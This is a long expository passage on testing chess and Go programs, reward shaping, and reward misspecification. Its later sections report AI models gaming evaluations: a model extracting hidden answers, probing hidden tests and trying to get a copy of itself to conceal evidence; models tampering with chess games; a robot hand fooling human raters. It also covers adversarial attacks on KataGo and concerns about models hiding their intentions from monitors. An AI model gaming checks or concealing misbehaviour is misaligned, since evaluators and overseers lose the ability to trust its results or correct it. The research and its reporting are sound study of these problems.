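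The four players' improvement shows that expert labels record what particular people thought at a particular time, but the group is small, and the result doesn't mean that a program's preferences should replace a grandmaster's. The rules of chess provide a way to correct labels for the strength of a move, since a move that experts dislike can still win games. The three reviewers preferred different puzzles, and there is no similar check on their preferences, so a programmer who wants to compute beauty has to decide whose taste to use.

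## Testing whether the evaluation is right

Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, so a programmer usually can't check an evaluation function one score at a time. Instead, developers mainly test a change to the function by playing the new version of the program against the old one, and they keep the change if the results are good enough. A match shows only the average effect of the evaluation, so researchers have also looked for ways to find mistakes in single positions.

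### Two hypotheses and a running total

Small improvements take many games to detect. If half the games are draws, chance typically shifts the result of a 1,000-game match between equal programs by about 8 Elo points, and many changes to Stockfish are worth only one or two points. Stockfish's developers also can't know beforehand how many games they will need.

They therefore use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which continues until the evidence is strong enough. It compares how probable the results so far would be under two hypotheses about the difference in Elo.

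Suppose the first hypothesis is that the versions are equal, so the new one wins 25% of the games, draws 50% and loses 25%. The second hypothesis is that the new version is 7 points stronger, so it wins 26%, draws 50% and loses 24%. A win is 26/25 times as probable under the second hypothesis, so it adds ln(26/25), or 0.039, to a running total. A loss adds ln(24/25), or −0.041, and a draw adds nothing. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, the source code for a simple version of the test, calculates the total this way.

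This total is the *log-likelihood ratio*. The test accepts the second hypothesis when the total reaches +2.94 and the first when it reaches −2.94. These bounds give each kind of error a probability of about 5%, because 0.95/0.05 is 19 and ln 19 is 2.94.

Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes two refinements. The test scores games in pairs, in which the two versions play the same opening twice, swapping colours. Its hypotheses are expressed in *normalized Elo*, which is the average gain divided by the spread of the results, so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how often the programs draw or which openings they play.

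The hypotheses depend on the purpose of the change. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Stockfish's fast test for an improvement compares 0 with +2. If a change only simplifies the program, the test compares −1.75 with +0.25. The standard formula for such tests gives these chances of passing:

| True difference in normalized Elo | Passes as an improvement | Passes as a simplification |
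|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | under 0.1% | 5% |
| −0.75 | 0.6% | 50% |
| 0 | 5% | 90% |
| +1 | 50% | 99% |
| +2 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A change that doesn't affect the program's playing strength will usually pass if it removes code and fail if it adds code. This keeps useless code from building up, but a simplification that slightly weakens the program can also pass.

### A test from February 2026

In February 2026 Stockfish's developers tested a network without the inputs that recorded attacks on a king. Removing them saved 13 megabytes and slightly reduced the calculation needed after each move. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) gives the results of a fast test and a slower one.

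| | Fast games | Slower games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 33,664 | 46,896 |
| New version won | 8,864 | 12,077 |
| New version lost | 8,636 | 11,881 |
| Draws | 16,164 | 22,938 |
| Approximate Elo difference | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Final log-likelihood ratio | 2.93 | 2.94 |

The log-likelihood ratio for the fast games can be reproduced from the published counts:

1. The new version's average score was (8,864 + ½ × 16,164)/33,664, or 0.50339. That is 0.00339 above a half, which gives the 2.4 Elo points.
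2. The results of the pairs give a standard deviation of 0.2615 per game.
3. The difference in normalized Elo is 347.4 × 0.00339/0.2615, or 4.50. The constant 347.4 is 800/ln 10.
4. The midpoint between the two hypotheses, −1.75 and +0.25, is −0.75. The observed 4.50 is 5.25 above it.
5. The log-likelihood ratio is approximately the number of games, times the distance between the hypotheses, times the distance from the midpoint, divided by 347.4². This is 33,664 × 2 × 5.25/347.4², or 2.93.

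In ordinary Elo, the two hypotheses were that the new version was about 0.9 points weaker or 0.1 points stronger. The test favoured the second, so the developers accepted the change as harmless, but they did not claim a gain of 2.4 points. A sequential test stops when the results look good enough, so it tends to overestimate the difference when a change passes. *How to use the sprtt package?*, a guide to statistical software for sequential tests, warns that estimates from these tests are often biased.

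Scoring the games in pairs greatly reduced the number needed. According to Stockfish's documentation, openings that give one side a clear advantage can greatly reduce the number of draws. With such openings, each version plays the better side once per pair, so much of the opening's effect cancels out. In the fast test, 8,501 of the 16,832 pairs ended in a tie. The variance was about half what it would have been if the test had treated every game as independent.

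### What winning a match leaves open

A match tests a new evaluation together with a search that the developers tuned for the old one. After one network change in 2025, they retuned the search, including its pruning and extensions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) reports that the retuned version won 27,616 fast games and lost 27,719, and failed the test for an improvement. The developers adopted it anyway because, like the network that gained only in slower games, it did better with more thinking time.

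The opponent is also nearly a copy of the program being tested. Andrew Grant, a chess programmer, defends this practice in a forum thread, *SPRT when not used for self testing*. Suppose a program is 50 points weaker than a group of other programs, and a test shows that a change has reduced the gap to at most 45. The next test might check whether another change reduces it to 40. But if the first change gained 30 points, the gap is already 20, and the second change could make the program weaker and still pass. Testing each version against the last avoids this problem, but two versions with the same blind spot won't exploit it in each other.

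Even a mistake that only one version makes can be too rare to measure. Suppose it comes up once in 10,000 games and loses the program half a point each time. It would lower the program's rating by less than 0.04 Elo points and occur about three times in a test as long as the fast one of February 2026. A user who analyses such a position still gets a wrong answer.

### Positions with known answers

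An endgame tablebase can show whether a program's move throws away a win or a draw. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used tablebases to count Leela's errors in endgames with three and four pieces. It compared an intermediate and a strong version of Leela, testing each network with and without search. Unlike a match result, these comparisons help show whether a mistake comes from the network and whether search corrects it.

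A test that counts every move that keeps a win as correct doesn't detect aimless play unless it also measures the distance to the win. A program that plays endings with few pieces well may still evaluate crowded middlegames badly.

Programmers can test positions with more pieces using *test suites*, which are collections of positions that each have an accepted best move. The program gets a fixed time per position, and its score is the number of accepted moves it finds. Programmers can focus a suite on features that are rare in games, such as fortresses or quiet sacrifices, and can see exactly which positions a new version gets wrong.

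But these scores are a poor guide to playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network was very good at puzzles but sometimes failed to finish won games. A puzzle usually has one outstanding move, while most choices in a game are between moves of similar value. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, matches also provide much larger samples and test how a program manages its time. Suppose a new version solves six positions that the old one missed and misses two that the old one solved. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 29% of the time.

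The answers can be wrong too. A forced mate can be proven, but when the accepted move only leads to a better position, the answer depends on someone's judgment of that position.

### Scores that contradict each other

A tester who doesn't know the value of either of two positions may still know that the values must be equal. If a program scores them very differently, at least one score is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela with four checks:

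- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- If neither side has pawns or can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference.
- If the two sides exchange positions and the other player is now to move, the player to move should have the same prospects as before.
- If Leela plays the move it recommends, the evaluation should stay about the same.

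Three of the checks used 400,000 positions from recorded games, and the rotations and reflections used 200,000 artificial ones. Leela examined 400 positions before giving each evaluation, which could range from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The table shows how often its evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
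|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange of sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela was usually consistent, but some exceptions were large. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

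The rows aren't directly comparable because, for rotations and reflections, the researchers took the largest difference among seven versions of each position, which gave Leela more chances to fail. Leela probably did so well on the exchange of sides because its network always receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the two inputs are almost identical.

Searching eight times as many positions per evaluation reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest contradictions. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.05% of random positions, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% of those the algorithm produced. A random sample can therefore understate how often an evaluation will fail when someone is looking for its errors.

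Stockfish also failed all four checks, both with its network and with its old hand-written formula. Later work suggests that much of this came from shallow searches. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two such studies. Méndez and colleagues found inconsistencies in Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced them at a depth of 10 plies, but found far fewer when they searched deeper and used positions from real games.

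Passing these checks doesn't make an evaluation accurate. An evaluation that scored every position as zero would pass all four. Shannon's formula counts pieces and legal moves, so it gives a pawnless position the same score however the board is turned. It therefore passes the rotation check perfectly, but it evaluates positions much less accurately than Leela does.

### Language models on a rotated board

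Hu and colleagues used similar checks on six language models in late 2025. Each model received positions as text and gave a score in centipawns. The researchers called a pair of scores consistent if they differed by at most 300 centipawns, about the value of a bishop.

All six models did poorly when a pawnless board was rotated by 180 degrees. The best gave consistent scores for only 10.6% of 500 pairs. The models refused to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, and wrongly called 1,324 of these illegal or impossible. They often reported a second king that wasn't there.

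| Model | Average difference after rotation, in centipawns | Pairs included in the average | Inconsistent pairs in three other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 48 | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 32 | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 87 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 366 | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 50 | 39.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 104 | 40.9% |

The rotation averages leave out every pair in which a model refused to answer, failed to respond or claimed a forced mate. GPT-5.1 looks worst on these averages, but it gave ordinary scores more often than the other models, so more of its failures counted. The last column, which covers left-right reflection, exchange of colours and a description of the same position in words, leaves out the same kinds of pairs.

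The positions were unusual even before rotation, because the researchers had made random moves and then removed the pawns. This may explain some of the failures, but the models refused only 355 of the same positions before rotation. Many of the errors came from misreading the board, so the models failed before they could judge who was better. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, and the results are little evidence about newer models or about the others with reasoning switched on.

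### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, players place stones on a grid to enclose territory and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading Go program, learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does, and is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo.

The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, and in the games it could only make legal moves.

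The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against this version, and it found a deeper weakness. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often didn't fall until one move before the capture.

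| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search reduced the problem but did not solve it. At the first of these settings, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at the last, a move would take over an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. An amateur can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, although KataGo would easily beat the amateur. Ratings can't represent this cycle because they rank all players in a single order. KataGo's rating correctly described its results against ordinary opponents, who almost never created these rings of stones.

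A person could also exploit the weakness, without copying a precise sequence of computer moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even though KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

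In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. The second came from their suspicion that KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from neighbouring points, made large rings hard to recognize. They replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

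| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions. It used a different trick, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a situation where the rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing.

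The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Training against a known attack also took fairly little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. But KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which a person can pick up quickly. The vision transformer failed too, so the old network design is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers suspect self-play, since a program that always plays itself may never explore such positions.

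### Could the same happen in chess?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on a leading chess program. The closest work is the genetic search by Fluri and colleagues, which found positions that Leela evaluated inconsistently. They didn't train an opponent to steer games into such positions, so their results don't show that anyone could exploit these inconsistencies to win.

The lack of a known attack on chess programs is weak evidence that they are safe. Players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness before they trained a program to look for it. Chess programs may be harder to attack, because more search gave KataGo some protection and Stockfish searches millions of positions a second. An attacker might do best to aim for fortresses, where searching deeper helps least.

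## Using a score as the goal of a learning system

An engine that values a bishop at five pawns instead of three will make bad trades, such as a rook for a bishop and a pawn. But it still recognises checkmate, because that depends on the rules, not the evaluation. If its search finds a forced mate, it will give up both bishops to deliver it. The engine loses games because of the wrong value, and its developers can notice the losses and correct the number.

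The same mistake does more harm in a *reward function*, the rule that scores a learning system's behaviour. Training makes the system maximise that score, so a program rewarded for each piece it captures learns to capture pieces. If it captures many pieces and then loses the game, it still earns a high reward, so further training won't correct the mistake.

AlphaZero's reward was the result of the game, and training moved its network's estimates towards that result. If somebody had defined the result wrongly, the estimates would have moved towards the wrong definition. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on a standard reinforcement learning textbook, therefore recommends rewarding a chess program with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing for captures.

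### Five pawns before mate

Suppose a designer gives a program 10 points for checkmate and 1 point for each pawn it takes, to encourage progress during the game. White can checkmate now for 10 points, or take five pawns first and earn 15. The program therefore learns to put off winning.

The program will also risk the win to take the pawns first. If p is the chance that White can still give mate after taking them, and White earns nothing more otherwise, the longer line is worth 5 + 10p on average. This is more than 10 whenever p is above 0.5, so the program will accept almost an even chance of losing a certain win. Raising the reward for mate to 1,000 reduces the acceptable risk to half a percent, but the program still takes the pawns first when that is safe.

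Another possible fix is to make later rewards count for less. Many learning systems multiply a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, for each step of delay. Here a step is a White move and Black's reply. Mating immediately is worth 10 points and taking one pawn first is worth 1 + 10γ, so White mates immediately only if γ is below 0.9. But with γ at 0.9, a mate 40 steps away is worth about 0.15 points, less than taking a pawn now. A discount strong enough to stop the delay therefore also makes the program favor small immediate gains over long plans.

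### A bonus that cancels out

Designers add such bonuses because the real reward can be very rare. A program that starts with random moves rarely gives checkmate, so it has little to learn from. Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*, and it has gone wrong in well-known ways. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), cites an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

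Klassen shows the fault with a simpler case. The rider loses 1 point for every step and gains a bonus of 3 for a step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider gains a point every time it goes forward and back. If the rider loses another 3 points for a step back, it loses 2 points over the two steps, as it would without any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from state s to state s':

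```
F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
```

Their theorem is that this bonus leaves the best *policy* unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a game of N steps add up to

```
[Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + ... + [Φ(sN) − Φ(sN−1)]
    = Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)
```

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If Φ is zero when the game is over, only −Φ(s0) remains, and no move can change it because it depends only on the starting position.

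For the chess example, let Φ be the number of Black's pawns missing from the board, or zero once the game has ended. Suppose two are already missing, so Φ(s0) is 2.

| White's choice | Bonus for captures | Bonus on the mating move | Reward for mate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate now | 0 | −2 | 10 | 8 |
| Take five pawns, then mate | +5 | −7 | 10 | 8 |

White still earns a point for each pawn it captures, but gives all the points back at the end. The two lines tie at 10 − Φ(s0) because the original reward of 10 for mate is the same in both. With γ at 0.9, the original reward is 10 for mating now and 5.9 for mating five steps later. The bonus lowers each by 2, so mating now stays ahead by the same amount.

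This Φ also rises when Black promotes a pawn, which is bad for White, so it isn't a very good potential. The theorem still holds because it doesn't require the potential to be a good estimate.

### What the theorem assumes

The bonus can make the learner prefer a worse ending if the potential Φ is not zero there. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, reaching the first ending is worth 1,000γ and reaching the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99. In the chess example, if the five captured pawns still counted in Φ after mate, taking them first would again earn five points more. Setting Φ to zero at every ending, including positions where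 training stops a game because it has gone on too long, removes the problem.

The other assumptions are these:

- The next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, possibly with some randomness. Researchers call such a setting a *Markov decision process*.
- The opponent is part of the environment. Black's replies may be random, but their probabilities in a given position have to stay the same while White learns.
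- If γ is 1, every game has to end, whatever the learner does. In chess the fifty-move rule takes care of this.

The second assumption fails if Black is learning too. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the theorem to this case, with a separate potential for each player. The bonuses then preserve the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

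Other bonuses can turn one game into another, though a designer may want that. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain if both cooperated. If each player's reward becomes the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng and colleagues' bonus is the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policies in every environment. Another kind of bonus may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to show that it is.

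### Turning an estimate into a safe bonus

The bonus works because it lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. As Klassen points out, if Φ were the exact value of each state, the best action would always be worth 0 and any other action less. The learner could then see a mistake at once instead of waiting for the end of the game. A good potential therefore approximates the exact value, and chess programmers have been trying to write such approximations since Shannon. A designer who wants to use Shannon's formula in a reward can use it as Φ.

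Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the learner with Φ as its first estimate. So the bonus is an estimate in the form of a reward. KnightCap's programmers similarly started it with ordinary piece values and had it correct them using the results of games.

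The theorem doesn't guarantee that a program will learn faster or find the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested bonuses of this form on a humanoid robot and found that they barely sped up learning, although the choice of bonus size mattered less than it did with ordinary bonuses.

### When the test is wrong

Adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. In chess, the original reward can be the result of the game. Most tasks have no such result, so someone has to write a test for success.

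In programming, the score usually comes from automated tests that the finished code has to pass. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI model gets the code and a description of a bug, but not the tests. Expert engineers checked the problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

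In one problem, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In another, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three. OpenAI chose the hardest problems for the audit, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. That share is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit.

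GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it knew about the option from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts, so they had seen them in training. A higher score on this benchmark could therefore come from remembering more of the training data.

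OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human-supervised AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249.

The best pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks, in eight months. The lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. With the higher count, the minimum is 105. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to reject an incomplete repair. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. A model could also have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly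 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Training a model on tests like these would reward it for the wrong things. It would learn to guess what the test's author had in mind from the strict tests, and to stop before the job was finished from the weak ones. The weak tests are harder to notice because they raise the score.

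### Does cheating count?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had this kind of trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a *50% time horizon*, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

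| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Each row uses the same attempts, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The interval in the middle row is so wide because excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The usual rule may also underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve honestly a task it cheated on. METR relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

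METR had no equivalent of the Laws of Chess, so it had to decide what counted as a success, and its result depended heavily on that decision.

Cheating of this kind is an example of *specification gaming*, which means meeting the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. The chess-puzzle generator did this when it earned rewards by adding spare queens. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models told to win at chess tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in models from all the leading AI companies. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason increased it substantially, and models also exploited flaws more often when they reasoned for longer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular tricks in training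 or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

If developers penalize the cheating they detect, the detector becomes part of the reward, and a model can raise its score by cheating less or by hiding it better. METR thinks OpenAI was right not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because such training would have pushed the model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI kept its monitoring separate from the reward, and the monitoring found incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that such behaviour was still easy to see. It says it could become more worried if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

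### Learning the reward from people

For a task such as summarizing an article, there are no tests to run. Developers often get a reward from human judgement instead:

1. A language model writes two responses to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. After many such choices, the developers train a *reward model*, a second network that scores a response according to how likely people are to prefer it.
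4. The developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model in step 3 is an estimate of what people like, and step 4 makes its score the goal. The language model may then produce responses that score highly but that people would not like. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and the general worry goes back at least to Norbert Wiener in 1960.

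Directly measuring how optimising for a proxy score affects the true quality of responses would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold model. They used its choices to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised responses for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

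One of their methods was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score followed the formula

```
R(d) = d(α − βd)
```

where R is the gain in the gold score and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d measures how much the selection has changed the kind of response that comes out. Its square is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and for best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

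With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 6 responses gives a gain of about 0.75. The gain peaks at 1 with about 150 responses and falls back to 0.75 with 22,000, although the responses picked from 22,000 have the highest proxy scores. Gao and colleagues derived the curve's form from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found a similar rise and fall for reinforcement learning, with the formula R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

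Two kinds of error contribute to this, and the first is noise. A response may score highly partly because the proxy overrated it, just as minimax tends to pick positions that the evaluation has overrated. If the noise varies as much as true quality, and both follow a normal distribution, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. Such noise makes the gains smaller but can't make the gold score fall.

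Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. In their example, if the longer of two responses was usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the language model ends up writing far too much.

### What reduced the damage

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons withstood optimization better in these experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

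As a safeguard, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves too far from its original behaviour. In these experiments the penalty did less than expected. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Stopping early prevents the fall in the gold score, but the developer has to know when that score peaks, and the proxy's score doesn't show it.

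Collecting fresh human judgements during training is more promising, because the reward model then learns from the responses the language model has started to write. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They derived this from their formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. They reasoned that the new rounds would reduce the error from unfamiliar responses but not the error from noise.

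Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall there, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

It's still unclear how many human judgements a developer needs for a given amount of training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect, and treats accurate laws of this kind as a goal for future research.

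In all the experiments with a gold model, the gold score was correct by definition, but people who compare responses can be wrong about what they want or fooled by what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the people watching approved.

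## What chess shows about stating human goals

Since the late 1950s, when game programs began to learn, writers have drawn lessons from them about other machines. Nearly all accept that a machine with the wrong objective can do harm by pursuing it well. They disagree about whether people can state the right objective, and whether a machine could learn it from people instead.

### A victory on points

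Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, lectured on this in December 1959. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with machines like those of Shannon and Samuel. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to material, mobility and other factors, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews past games to find the weights that best fit the games that were won. Wiener reported that such machines could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

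He then imagined a learning machine that decides when to fire the weapons in a "push-button war". It couldn't learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and someone would have to write the rules for winning them. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to win "a nominal victory on points".

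Learning doesn't solve this problem. A checkers program adjusts its weights to win as the rules of checkers define winning. In the same way, the war machine would adjust its weights to win as the war-game rules define it, so better learning would make it more effective at pursuing the wrong result.

Wiener's argument also depends on speed. People can stop a machine only if they find out in time that they should. He compared people who don't get this feedback to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but can't stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt, with his bottles unsaleable, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose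 is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Letting people intervene works well when mistakes do little harm. Stockfish's developers have corrected its evaluation in release after release, and a bad version only loses some test games. Intervention works less well for the bottle factory, where the damage builds up unnoticed, and not at all for the war machine, where the first serious mistake might leave no chance for correction.

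### Knowing what to compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a different lesson from chess in *Unbounded analysis*. He calls a program an unbounded solution if it would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. In 1950, Shannon described one for chess that searches every line of play to the end. No computer beat the world champion in a match for another 47 years, but programmers knew all along what they were trying to approximate.

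In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and rightly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess opponent can reply in many ways, so no arrangement of gears could fix the next move. Minimax solves this problem by preparing an answer to every possible reply, and better gears would not have helped without that idea.

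Yudkowsky judges whether people understand a problem by whether they could write a program to solve it. He imagines a philosopher who says that a chess program should evaluate the "ideal goodness" of each move. A programmer writes the code that displays the board and reads the user's moves, using random numbers as placeholders for the goodness of moves, but has no idea how to calculate the real values. Shannon's search provides a way to evaluate moves in chess, but Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to write a program that would be a "nice AI", even for an impossibly large computer.

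Theorists have part of such a program. AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an exact description of an agent that would maximize a reward signal if it had unlimited computing power and nothing in its environment could alter or damage it. AIXI corresponds to exhaustive search in chess, but it has no equivalent of the line of code that determines who has won, because the reward has to be supplied separately.

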